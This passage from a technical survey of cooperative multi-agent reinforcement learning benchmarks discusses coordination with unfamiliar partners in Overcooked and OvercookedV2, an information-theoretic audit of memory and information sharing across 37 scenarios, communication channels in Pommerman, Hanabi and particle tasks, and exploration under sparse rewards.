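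Agents can also fail with new partners when their conventions don't clash, because a new partner may put them in situations they never saw in training. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) show this in *OvercookedV2* with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, one even-numbered and one odd-numbered, and the animal determines which one lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and names the animal. Whichever button Alice presses, he can get the answer right by checking whether the bulb's number is even. Yet agents trained in pairs failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs that his Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

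The researchers suspected the same problem in the original Overcooked, where both cooks see the whole kitchen. For each kitchen, they trained ten agents, each with a copy of itself, and then paired agents from different runs. In a second experiment, they repeatedly paired the agents during training, saved every tenth state of these games, and started later episodes from the saved states. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself. The table shows average scores in the three kitchens where agents from different runs had done badly together.

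| Kitchen | Normal training: with itself | Normal training: with a stranger | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Most of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar situations, such as a plate on an unusual counter. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is a poor test of coordination with strangers. However, the saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test, which may have made the partners somewhat less unfamiliar. Sizeable gaps also remained in two of the three kitchens.

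Unfamiliar observations may also explain part of the sighted agents' fall in the Prediction Game, but not the blind agents' fall, because a blind agent's input never changes. The blind agents kept guessing what their old partners would have done.

### Six measurements

For a broader check, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, audited 37 existing scenarios with six measurements. One compares scores, and the other five use information theory. Entropy, written H(A), measures how uncertain an agent's action A is. It is 0 bits if the agent always does the same thing, 1 bit for two equally likely actions and 2 bits for four. Mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty shrinks once something else, X, is known:

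I(X; A) = H(A) − H(A | X)

If an agent turns left at a wall and right elsewhere, and both happen equally often, knowing its observation removes the entire bit of uncertainty about its action. The conditional version, I(X; A | Z), where the vertical bar means "given", measures how much X reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows Z.

In the Prediction Game, an agent makes four choices with four options each, which gives 256 combinations, so its actions can carry at most 8 bits of information. The measured information between actions and observations, or between actions and memory, was low for agents trained together and significantly higher for agents trained with the cycling partners.

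In the formulas below, O is an agent's current observation, M is its memory, and τ is its record of observations and actions up to the previous step. The letters i and j denote two teammates. Each information measure is divided by the uncertainty it could have removed, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

**Memory–reactive gap.** This is the difference in average return J between agents with memory and agents that react only to the current observation:

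Δ = J(with memory) − J(without memory)

The audit compares matched training runs over ten random seeds. It counts an advantage only if a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between matched runs by size, gives a p-value below 0.05.

**Observation–action relevance.** This measures how well the current observation predicts the action:

I(O; A) / H(A)

A high value suggests an agent that mostly reacts to what is in front of it.

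**History–action relevance.** This measures what the agent's memory adds to that prediction:

I(M; A | O) / H(A | O)

At the T-Maze junction, the observation is the same whichever way the sign pointed, so a successful agent's turn depends entirely on memory. The value there is therefore 1.

**Private information flow.** This measures whether agent i's experience helps to predict agent j's action beyond what j's own experience reveals:

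I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ) / H(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ)

It is meant to detect meaningful partial observability, in which one agent sees something that another needs.

**Action coupling.** This measures whether two agents' simultaneous actions are related in a way that their current observations don't explain:

I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ) / H(Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ)

Suppose two cooks repeatedly meet in a corridor and take turns giving way. Their moves are then coordinated even though each cook sees the same view at every meeting.

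**Directed action information.** This measures how much agent i's past helps to predict what agent j does next, averaged over the T steps of an episode:

Σₜ I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ) / Σₜ H(Aⱼ | τⱼ)

The formula leaves out j's current observation, so it includes influence through the environment, such as when one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other sees it and picks it up.

With limited data, estimates of mutual information can be positive even for unrelated quantities. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of each agent's actions within each episode and repeated every calculation. Shuffling preserves how often an agent uses each action but breaks the link between its actions and everything else. They counted a property as present if the value from the original data exceeded the average value from the shuffled data.

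The researchers trained IPPO and MAPPO, each with and without memory, and took the highest value for any agent in any of the four setups. Because a single positive result was enough, the procedure leans towards finding that a benchmark has a property. The test for memory is stricter because it requires both a significant gap in returns and a history–action relevance above the shuffled value.

### What the audit found

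The scenarios come from several families. SMAX, from *JaxMARL*, imitates StarCraft battles. MaBrax divides the body of a simulated robot among several agents. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and the particle tasks are small exercises with moving dots. The table shows the number of scenarios in each family where the audit detected each property.

| Family | Memory raises returns | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed information |
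|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, old maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, new maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| **All** | **16 of 37** | **26 of 37** | **24 of 37** | **30 of 37** |

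Memory significantly raised returns in 43% of the 37 scenarios. History–action relevance exceeded its shuffled value in all of them, so the agents' actions appeared to depend on the past even where memory didn't significantly raise returns. Tessera and colleagues conclude that success on popular benchmarks often doesn't require the reasoning that the Dec-POMDP model describes.

Memory may not help in some benchmark families. A robot's joint angles and speeds may already determine the best movement. In the 2025 study, MaBrax agents without any observations still moved some of the robots forward somewhat. The Hanabi agents in that study saw the entire discard pile, so they did not need to remember it, and agents without memory scored almost the same as agents with it.

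But the absence of a gap can also mean that the agents with memory trained badly. In Asymmetric Advantages, one of the original Overcooked kitchens, both cooks see everything, so memory should make no difference, but the agents with memory scored 220 points less than those without it in the median run. A training problem of that size could easily hide a benefit of memory in another scenario.

### How far to trust the estimates

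Tessera and colleagues note two limits of their measurements. The measurements describe policies learned by IPPO and MAPPO, so a stronger or weaker algorithm could give different results on the same scenario. The information estimates are also noisy, especially with long histories or many actions, and they advise caution with borderline cases.

The noise is a particular problem for private information flow, because the true value is zero in every scenario, whether or not the task hides anything important. In a decentralised team, an agent chooses its action from its own history and observation, plus chance. Given that exact history and observation, nothing a teammate has seen can improve a prediction of the action.

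Estimates can still be positive because the calculation compares each moment with similar moments rather than identical ones, and the teammate's history helps tell those similar moments apart. Shuffling doesn't correct for this because it also breaks the link between an agent's action and its own observation.

The results for agents without memory show how large such errors can be. These agents can't use the past, so their true history–action relevance is zero. But in the original Overcooked's Coordination Ring, the audit estimated it at 0.17, compared with 0.09 for agents with memory. So the figure of 26 scenarios is evidence that teammates' experiences and actions are statistically related in those scenarios, but only weak evidence that any agent needed what its teammate knew.

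Action coupling can also underestimate coordination. Two agents that always repeat the same pair of actions follow a perfect convention, but their actions have no entropy, leaving no uncertainty to explain. The blind Prediction Game teams came close to this case. The memory column is the most reliable one in the table because the gap in returns avoids all of these estimation problems.

### Overcooked with a hidden recipe

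OvercookedV2 is designed to make hidden information matter. Each cook sees only the area within a set distance. The game offers several ingredients and draws a recipe at random for each episode. A block in the kitchen displays the recipe to any cook close enough to see it. Delivering the wrong dish can lower the score. Designers can also randomise the cooks' starting positions.

Gessler and colleagues built six kitchens around this idea, a simple and a harder version of each of three problems:

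- In Grounded Coordination, one cook sees the recipe and the other does the cooking. The first can press a button that shows the recipe to both, but each press costs points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation there is no such button. The cooks only receive a signal when a delivery was correct, and strangers have to work out a code from this feedback during the game.
- In Demo Cook there is neither a button nor a signal. A cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that its partner puts in the pot.

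The audit detected private information flow in 20% of the original kitchens and 82% of those in OvercookedV2. Tessera and colleagues regard this rise as a check on their measure, since it matches what the designers intended. The match is encouraging but only approximate, because the six kitchens built for OvercookedV2 can't account for the whole rise. The other five of the eleven audited OvercookedV2 kitchens were carried over from the original game, and at least three of them must be among the nine that tested positive.

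Memory did not significantly raise returns in any of the eleven. One likely reason is that cooks can leave messages in the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues saw agents signal the recipe by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. The ingredient stays there, so the partner can look at it again instead of remembering it. A task can therefore require information from a teammate without requiring memory.

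Such signals are conventions, and they failed badly with unfamiliar partners. Training from varied starting states, which had solved this problem in the original game, helped much less here. Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary choices by randomly swapping interchangeable parts of the task, such as ingredients, narrowed the gap, but scores stayed low.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) have since obtained different results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* by having language models write the cooks' policies as computer programs. Each model received the rules and the goal of working well with unknown partners, then tested its programs only with copies of themselves and revised them. The table gives average scores in three of the kitchens, first with the partner from the same run and then with partners from other runs of the same method.

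| Method | Grounded Coordination, simple | Test-Time Protocol, simple | Demo Cook, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 195 / 40 |
| Varied starting states | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 192 / 60 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 162 / 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 | 213 / 211 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 | 212 / 203 |

The programs performed almost as well with partners from other runs. Separate runs of one model may arrive at similar ideas, which would make them easier partners than true strangers, but Chirra and colleagues found that programs from different model families were also compatible. Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the six kitchens. The hidden recipe is the same for every method, so the brittle signals came from how the earlier agents learned. This illustrates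 the first limitation of the audit, that a measurement taken on one kind of agent may not hold for another.

### Old and new StarCraft maps

The audit detected private information flow in 67% of both the old SMAX maps (6 of 9) and the new ones (2 of 3). Tessera and colleagues suggest that SMACv2's redesign may not have increased the flow of information between agents as intended. But the comparison covers few scenarios, and a different result on one new map would have changed the new maps' figure to 33% or 100%.

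Even if the two rates are equal, the main claims about SMACv2 can stand. Ellis and colleagues showed that a fixed list of actions no longer wins once soldiers and starting positions vary. That result concerns whether agents must observe the battle, which an agent can do without anything from its teammates. The claim about teammates' information rests on the extended partial observability challenge, in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it. The audit didn't include that challenge. It used the ordinary scenarios with 5, 10 and 20 soldiers per side, where hidden information had already seemed to add less difficulty than the variety in soldiers and starting positions.

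The audit also found that memory helps on all nine old maps, although open-loop agents, which received the time step but didn't observe the battle, had won on many of the original versions. Both findings can hold because an agent with memory can count the steps and follow a memorised plan, which an agent without memory or a clock can't do. A benefit from memory on an old map may therefore have little to do with working out what is hidden.

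The simulator may matter as well. According to *JaxMARL*, the scripted enemy in SMAC often fails to chase soldiers that run away. The one in SMACv2 uses information about the whole battlefield and attacks whoever is closest, so opponents can make it keep switching between two targets. SMAX has fewer types of soldier, and its scripted enemy searches for opponents using only local information. A team may need to remember or share different things against each of these enemies, so the audit's results for SMAX don't automatically apply to StarCraft itself.

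### Changing the information instead of the network

The memory–reactive gap compares two kinds of neural network, which may differ in more than their ability to remember. Tao and colleagues propose a test for single agents that keeps the network as similar as possible and changes what the agent sees. They call a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state score higher than agents with less, when other factors are roughly equal. On such a task, memory can help by recovering some of the missing information.

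Their example is the board game Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid. The game allows three levels of information:

- The agent learns only whether its last shot hit, so it has to remember where it has already fired.
- The agent sees a map of all its past hits and misses. It no longer needs memory, because the map contains everything it could have remembered.
- The agent also sees the ships.

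The score at the first level, without memory, is the baseline. An agent that remembers perfectly should match the score at the second level, so the difference between these two scores is the most that memory can add. Agents usually can't match the third level, because memory can't reveal a ship that the agent has never hit.

In tests on simulated robots, the researchers hid part of the robot's state, such as the speeds of its joints, from agents with memory and compared them with agents that had no memory but saw the full state. The agents with memory did better in most of these tasks, even though the others already had all the information, so something other than recovering the hidden state must have helped them. An audit based only on the performance gap between networks with and without memory would have counted such tasks as requiring memory.

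Training settings can distort the comparison too. Tao and colleagues found that wider networks and more parallel copies of the environment generally raised scores, even with the same total amount of experience, so they recommend keeping such settings constant within each task. But on the particle tasks, the 2026 audit's default settings gave MAPPO agents without memory 128 parallel copies and those with memory only 16. The IPPO agents had 16 in both cases, so their comparison is fairer.

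Tao and colleagues applied their test to tasks including the T-Maze, Battleship, mazes and robots controlled from camera images. Three learning methods with memory scored higher than agents that saw only the basic observations and lower than agents with more information, as expected if the gains come from remembering.

The collection has no multi-agent tasks, but the method can also be applied to teams. Ellis and colleagues used a version of it in the extended partial observability challenge, where they varied how many agents could see each enemy. An equivalent test for OvercookedV2 would show the recipe to both cooks and measure how much their score rises.

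## Communication channels and what they make agents share

When one agent sees something its teammate needs to know, the benchmark's design determines how the agent can share it. Pommerman's Team Radio variant has a channel for messages, which have no other effect on the game. In the card game Hanabi, players give each other clues, but every clue takes up a turn. SMAC and object transport offer neither messages nor clues, so an agent can share information only through its behavior.

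Communication over an explicit channel can be hard to learn, even though sending a message usually carries no penalty. *Learning Translations* (2024) points out that sending a message earns no reward until the listener knows how to use it. The listener gains nothing by attending to messages that don't mean anything yet.

### Six bits per step

In Team Radio, each agent sends two words per step from a dictionary of eight. This allows 8 × 8 = 64 different messages, or log₂ 64 = 6 bits per step, the same capacity that *Know your Enemy* (2023) gives. The table compares this capacity with some things a teammate might want to report.

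| Report | Possibilities | Bits | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender's last move | 5 | 2.3 | 1 |
| The sender's next action | 6 | 2.6 | 1 |
| An enemy's square on the board | 121 | 6.9 | 2 |
| A bomb's square and remaining time | 1,210 | 10.2 | 2 |
| The walls and passages in a full 9 by 9 view | 3⁸¹ | 128 | 22 |

Allies start in opposite corners, so each knows where the other begins. An agent can therefore tell its teammate its exact position throughout the game by using one word per step to report its last move, leaving the second word for something else. A bomb warning takes two steps to send, and each message arrives one step after it is sent, but the warning still arrives in time because a new bomb takes ten steps to explode. The radio is too slow, however, to transmit a complete view of the changing board.

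According to Resnick and colleagues, an agent receives two zeros only on the first step or when its teammate is dead, so after the first step it can infer from two zeros that its teammate has died. In contests, an agent that takes too long to answer also sends zeros, so this inference isn't completely reliable.

Other benchmarks restrict messages much less. In mate-gym, where a team of cameras faces a team of targets, an agent can send text or a list of numbers to one teammate or to all of them.

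### What teammates tell each other in Pommerman

*Pow-Wow* (Yoneda, Walter and Naradowsky, 2020) studied what people say when they play Pommerman together. Pairs of volunteers sat at separate terminals and could communicate only by typing, with no limit on the number of messages. They played against Hakozaki, the search-based team that won the 2018 contest. In the 80 games kept for analysis, the pairs won 15, tied 17, lost 48 and exchanged 2,513 messages.

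Most pairs began by agreeing on a target and telling each other where they were, as in "Let's corner top right enemy together". Players often told their partner what to do in games they won, while in tied games they more often described what they saw or were doing and left their partner to work out what to do. This doesn't prove that giving orders wins games, since players who already have an enemy trapped may have more orders to give. There was also no comparison group without chat.

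The researchers then tested how much such information helped trained agents. They put each agent's position directly into its teammate's observation at every step, along with the position of the target enemy whenever the agent could see it. The table shows the results of 50 games against the scripted SimpleAgent.

| Agents | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without shared information | 8 | 38 | 4 |
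| With shared information | 21 | 22 | 7 |

Sharing information more than doubled the number of wins, but losses also rose slightly. If a tie counts as half a win, the score rises only from 27 to 32. Yoneda and colleagues suggest that the informed agents attacked the same enemy more often, which also gave them more practice at fighting two against one. But these agents did not use the radio. Sending both positions in full over it would take about 14 bits per step, more than twice its capacity, and the receiver would have to learn what the words meant.

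It is hard to tell from the contest results how much the radio helps. The agent that Huynh and colleagues trained without messages lost to strong opponents from 2019, but it did hardly better against Hakozaki, which also had no radio, so the lack of messages may not explain its losses. Even a large benefit from the radio would not show that agents can develop a code themselves, because designers could fix the meaning of the messages by hand, as in *Sample Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Adversarial Games with Limited Teammate Communication*.

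*Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018), which describes the best learned entry of the 2018 contest, reports that the agent, which had no radio, had trouble learning to cooperate with a teammate it couldn't see. There is thus reasonable evidence that Pommerman teammates benefit from shared information, but little evidence that trained agents have learned to share it over the radio.

### Three particle tasks

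The particle tasks are much simpler than Pommerman. Agents are dots that move around a plane with a few landmarks. Three of these tasks differ in who knows the goal and how they can communicate it:

- In Speaker-Listener, the speaker sees which landmark is the goal but can't move. The listener can move but doesn't know the goal, so it depends on the speaker's messages, each of which consists of three numbers.
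- In Simple Reference, both agents move, and each sees the other's goal. They can exchange messages of ten numbers.
- In Simple Spread, the agents have to cover different landmarks and have no channel.

Tessera and colleagues used these tasks as a case study in their 2026 audit. The table shows how much the return rose when agents had memory, and how much one agent's past helped predict another's next action (the audit's directed action information, from 0 to 1).

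| Task | Message size | Gain from memory | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener | 3 | 14.84 | above 0.15 |
| Simple Reference | 10 | 6.50 | low |
| Simple Spread | no channel | 2.50 | about 0.12 |

One agent influenced another most strongly in Speaker-Listener, where the channel is narrow. In Simple Reference, the agents' memory contributed little to their choice of action, and it contributed less as training went on. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the wide channel, which makes the goal available at every step.

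A narrower channel can require the listener to use memory. Suppose a speaker has to name one of 100 landmarks. With 100 symbols, it can repeat the full answer at every step, and the listener can act on the latest message alone. With only ten symbols, the speaker needs two messages, and the listener has to remember the first until the second arrives.

But this can't fully explain the results. Three symbols are enough to name one of three landmarks in a single message, so a listener with a good code would not need memory even in Speaker-Listener. Memory may have helped there in other ways, for example by making training easier. The tasks also differ in their rewards and in who can move, so a gain of 14.84 in one isn't necessarily more important than a gain of 6.50 in another. Simple Spread has no channel, but it gained the least from memory.

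Another possible explanation for the low values in Simple Reference is that the agents made little use of the messages. Agents that depend heavily on messages should perform worse when noise corrupts them. When the researchers added random errors to the observations of agents without memory, performance fell less in Simple Reference than in Simple Spread, which gives this explanation some support. It is clearer that agents use messages in Speaker-Listener, because a listener that reliably reaches the right landmark can only have learned of it from the speaker.

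A channel can also be narrow because it limits how often agents can use it. In *R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication*, Wang, Everett and How (2019) gave two agents a shared budget of 20 messages for about 100 steps. The agents had to reach their goals at the same moment. When they could observe everything, versions of the algorithm with and without memory did about equally well. When they depended on the messages, the algorithm needed memory in its critic, and versions with no memory or with memory only in the policy failed.

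### Hanabi: clues that cost a turn

In Hanabi, each player holds cards facing outward, so everyone except their owner can see them. Together, the players build a stack in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit any stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

On each turn in Hanabi, a player can play a card, discard one or give a clue. A clue names a colour or a number and points out every card in a teammate's hand that matches it. The team starts with eight clue tokens, and giving a clue uses one of them as well as the player's turn. Discarding a card recovers a token, but the team may later need that card. Some OvercookedV2 kitchens have a similar trade-off, where a cook can give up points to display the recipe.

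Because clues are scarce, players need each one to convey more than its literal meaning. Suppose Ann points out Ben's only red card. Ben now knows its colour but not whether it fits on the red stack. If the two have a convention that a clue about a single card means "play this", he can play it at once. If Ben is used to a partner who means "keep this for later" by the same clue, he will hold on to the card and waste Ann's clue. If the two conventions are swapped, he will play a card that Ann wanted him to keep, and the team could lose a life. Tessera and colleagues (2025) describe the main challenge as inferring why a teammate gave a particular clue.

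Remembering the clues mattered less. In the 2026 audit, memory raised the score by only 0.279 points, which was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the standard software tracks what past clues have revealed about each card and includes this in the observation.

The audit also detected no private information flow in Hanabi, although each player sees the cards that the other can't. The clues may still work, because the measure counts only what a teammate's experience adds to the receiver's own, and a clue becomes part of the receiver's experience once it arrives. Successful communication can therefore lower this measure.

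### Testing whether messages matter

Researchers can test a channel's effect by training the same agents with and without it. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning for Navigation via Structured State Abstraction* (2023) did this with two agents and found that they performed significantly better with a channel. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, accept such a gain as proof that agents use the channel. The absence of a gain is weaker evidence that they don't, because agents that exchange useful messages may do no better than agents that coordinate through conventions without a channel.

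A quicker test is to remove the agents' messages after training. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) replaced every message with 0 in a task on a 6-by-6 grid. With messages, the agents succeeded in 89.4% of attempts when they could see the whole grid and in 31.9% when they couldn't. Removing the messages lowered both success rates, with a larger relative drop when the view was limited.

Lowe and colleagues warn that this test can mislead because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance may drop even if the messages contained nothing useful. This is less of a concern here because 0 was one of the two messages the agents normally sent, but a constant 0 could still appear in situations where the listener had always received a 1.

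### Messages that nobody uses

Many studies measure whether an agent's messages match its actions or observations, which Lowe and colleagues call positive signalling. They distinguish this from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does, and show that positive signalling can occur without positive listening.

In one experiment, two agents saw a table of payoffs, sent each other a message and then chose their actions simultaneously. The payoffs changed every round, and the agents' interests only partly aligned. The researchers measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Its highest possible value is 0.69 nats with two actions, 1.39 with four and 2.08 with eight.

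| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Each message replaced by a random one | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The sender's messages matched its actions equally well in both rows, and rewards were nearly the same, even though the receiver in the second row saw only random messages. The apparent communication in the first row is therefore not enough to show that the receiver used the messages.

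Messages matched actions because of the network's design. The same layers produced both, and training made these layers represent situations that called for different actions differently. The messages then differed too, even without training to make them differ. When separate networks produced the messages and the actions, the match almost disappeared.

The receivers had little reason to use the messages because they could already infer the other agent's likely action from the payoffs. When Lowe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict that action, leaving out the message hardly reduced the network's accuracy.

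### Measuring the effect on the receiver

To test for listening directly, researchers can hold the situation constant and change only the message. Lowe and colleagues call the result the causal influence of communication:

1. Choose a situation and keep the receiver's observation fixed.
2. Give the receiver each possible message in turn and record the probabilities of its actions.
3. Calculate the mutual information between message and action for this situation.
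4. Repeat this for many situations and take the average.

Changing the message had almost no effect in 89.3% of the payoff games with two actions, 97.9% of those with four and 99.9% of those with eight.

Researchers have to calculate the influence of messages on actions separately for each situation. Suppose a receiver in one situation goes left with probability 0.9 after message A and 0.1 after message B, and in another situation the probabilities are reversed. If both messages are equally common in each situation, the message carries 0.53 bits of information about the action. But if a researcher pools the two situations in equal numbers, the receiver goes left half the time after either message, and the measured influence is zero.

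The same problem affects a table in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, which shows how often the second agent chose each action after each message from the first. The second agent moved right 38% of the time after a 0 and 29% after a 1. Over all five actions, the messages carried less than 0.01 bits of information each about the second agent's choice. The true influence could be larger, since the table combines all situations.

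*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. Predictions generally improved when messages were longer or the vocabulary was larger. In the particle tasks, influence was strongest over the narrow channel, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the classifier results, because those tasks differed in much more than channel width. A classifier can also succeed when the receiver ignores the messages, if both agents are reacting to the same events.

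A positive result can also mean very little, because under the original definition an agent listens if any message changes its behavior at all, compared with receiving zeros. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak demand and proposes a stricter version. The usual measurement of causal influence is also limited because it covers only the receiver's next action. In Pommerman, a message about an enemy's position might change the route an agent takes over the next twenty steps, so a researcher would have to compare whole stretches of play to measure the effect.

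### When the listener may be an opponent

Teammates with a shared reward have no reason to lie to each other. When agents have different rewards, the payoffs determine whether a listener can believe a message that has no direct effect on those rewards. Lowe and colleagues added a communication channel to three classic games that show the difference.

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player loses by honestly announcing its choice or by believing a false announcement, so both do best to ignore the channel. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can promise to cooperate, but defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the other does, so the promise isn't credible in a single round. In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. An announcement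 is believable because once the listener accepts it, neither person gains by going elsewhere.

The trained agents did not learn to communicate in any of the three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they averaged 1.001 points, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection; mutual cooperation would have earned them 3 each. In Battle of the Sexes, they averaged 1.5 points, the best average possible, by settling on one event. The payoffs never changed in these experiments, so each agent could adapt to the other's habits without messages. Lowe and colleagues cite research in which people did use communication to earn more in such games.

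In Pommerman's Team Radio, only the teammate receives an agent's words. Enemies can't listen in or send false messages, so the environment can't test secrecy or deception over the channel. Signals through behavior are less private, because an agent that walks towards a target to guide its ally also shows its plan to any enemy close enough to see it. Agents in the extended StarCraft challenge have to guide their allies this way, but the enemy follows a fixed script and can't learn to read these signals.

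## Sparse rewards and exploration

Agents can't start learning until some of their actions have earned more reward than others. When a task gives reward only after a long sequence of correct actions, an untrained team must first complete that sequence by chance. Each additional agent that must take part makes this less likely.

### The chance of a first success

Suppose each agent has five actions, and a team of n agents earns a reward only if every agent chooses the right action L times in a row. If they all choose at random, an attempt succeeds with probability

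(1/5)^(n × L)

The table gives the average number of attempts until the first success.

| Correct steps in a row | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 625 | 15,625 |
| 4 | 625 | 390,625 | 244 million |
| 6 | 15,625 | 244 million | 3.8 trillion |

Adding a second agent increases the difficulty as much as doubling the task's length. Real tasks are easier because many action sequences lead to the goal, but the number of agents still matters. If agents wander independently and each is at the goal 1% of the time, two are there together 0.01% of the time, and three 0.0001%. When any one agent can earn the reward alone, extra agents help, and having three raises the chance to about 3%.

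Agents that learn separately also need to progress at a similar pace. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) tested this in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a chase with three predators and a slow prey. Each predator earns 1 point if at least two of them are next to the prey at once. A predator that has learned to approach the prey gets nothing until a partner has learned it too, and may learn to stop approaching before then. Independent actor-critic agents never learned to catch the prey, and their average return stayed at about zero.

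SEAC, the proposed remedy, lets each agent learn from the others' experience as well as its own. It weights another agent's action by the learner's probability of choosing it divided by the other agent's probability. An action with probability 0.3 for the learner and 0.2 for the other agent therefore counts 1.5 times. SEAC agents reached an average return of 1.93. MADDPG, an algorithm with a centralised critic, reached 2.04 without sharing experience in this way, so sharing is not the only solution.

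### Pommerman's bomb problem

In Pommerman, agents must lay bombs to win, but laying bombs is also the action most likely to kill them while they are learning. They therefore tend to stop doing it, which keeps them alive but leaves them shut in and unable to attack.

Resnick and colleagues, who designed Pommerman, found that neither DQN nor PPO learned to play successfully against SimpleAgent without a shaped reward and a very large batch (the set of recorded steps from which the algorithm calculates an update). They acknowledged that researchers must solve this problem before the game can test anything specific to multi-agent learning. Imitation was easier, and agents that learned to copy SimpleAgent won at least as often as SimpleAgent itself, about 20% of free-for-all games.

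In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao and colleagues, who built Skynet, calculated how dangerous random exploration is. They considered an agent that has just laid its only bomb and then, at each step, randomly stands still or moves in one of four directions. Nothing else on the board moves. Over the next nine steps, there are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 possible action sequences.

There is no need to list them all. The number of sequences that end on a given square is the sum of those that were on that square or next to it one step earlier. Walking into a wall counts as standing still, and an agent that has left the bomb's square can't return to it. The share of sequences that end in the flames is the probability of suicide:

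- On an empty board, the best case for the agent, it is 16%.
- On a typical starting board, it is between 38% and 46%, depending on the corner.
- In a corridor between wooden walls, with a long-range bomb, only one of the 1,953,125 sequences is safe.

An agent usually needs several bombs to reach its enemies. If each one kills it with probability x, the probability that it dies by the kth bomb is

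1 − (1 − x)ᵏ

If an agent has a 40% chance of dying from each bomb, it has a 98% chance of dying from one of eight bombs. Even at the empty board's 16% chance per bomb, the total would be 75%. An agent that survives all eight still receives no reward until the game ends.

Rewards can also be deceptive, because opponents often blow themselves up. An agent that stood in a corner all game then receives the reward for winning, and training reinforces standing in the corner.

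Gao and colleagues tested whether intermediate rewards were enough by training PPO against opponents that never moved. Agents earned 0.5 for killing an opponent and smaller amounts for destroying walls, collecting power-ups and moving around. After five days and 400,000 games, they had not won once. The intermediate rewards didn't help because the agents rarely survived long enough to reach the larger ones.

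The agents learned the task once the researchers added a later version of Skynet's filter against deadly moves. For each possible action, the filter calculates how many steps the agent would then need to get out of range of every bomb, and allows the action only if the agent could do so before a bomb explodes. It treats bombs and opponents as stationary and squares hidden by fog as walls. The filter solves the bomb problem by supplying knowledge of the rules, so the later wins are not evidence that the learning algorithm can explore safely by itself.

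*Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) supplies the same kind of knowledge through demonstrations. Some copies of the learner imitate a player that searches only a few moves ahead. This player can lay a bomb and escape, though it is not an expert. Imitating it made learning considerably more efficient against different opponents.

### Backplay: starting near the end

A learner can also reach its first reward sooner by starting close to the reward. *Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) takes a recording of a reasonably good game and begins training from positions near its end. It then moves the starting point back in stages until the agent plays from the real beginning. The method needs the recorded positions but not the actions, and the simulator must be able to start from any position.

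Starting an agent near the end of a task and gradually moving the start back can greatly reduce the number of attempts it needs. In an idealised task that requires ten correct choices in a row, each among five actions, random play from the beginning succeeds about once in 9.8 million attempts. An agent that starts one step from the end needs about five attempts to find the last action. If it learns that action perfectly and then starts one step earlier, it needs about five more to find the previous action, and about 50 for the whole task. Resnick and colleagues prove a similar exponential saving for a simplified navigation task.

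Their Pommerman experiments used free-for-all games against three copies of the search agent that had won the June 2018 contest. The same agent supplied the demonstrations. For training on 100 boards, the starting positions moved back as follows:

| From training epoch | Steps before the end of the recorded game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–31 |
| 85 | 24–63 |
| 170 | 56–127 |
| 255 | 120–255 |
| 340 | 248–511 |
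| 425 | 504–799 |
| 510 | Beginning of the game only |

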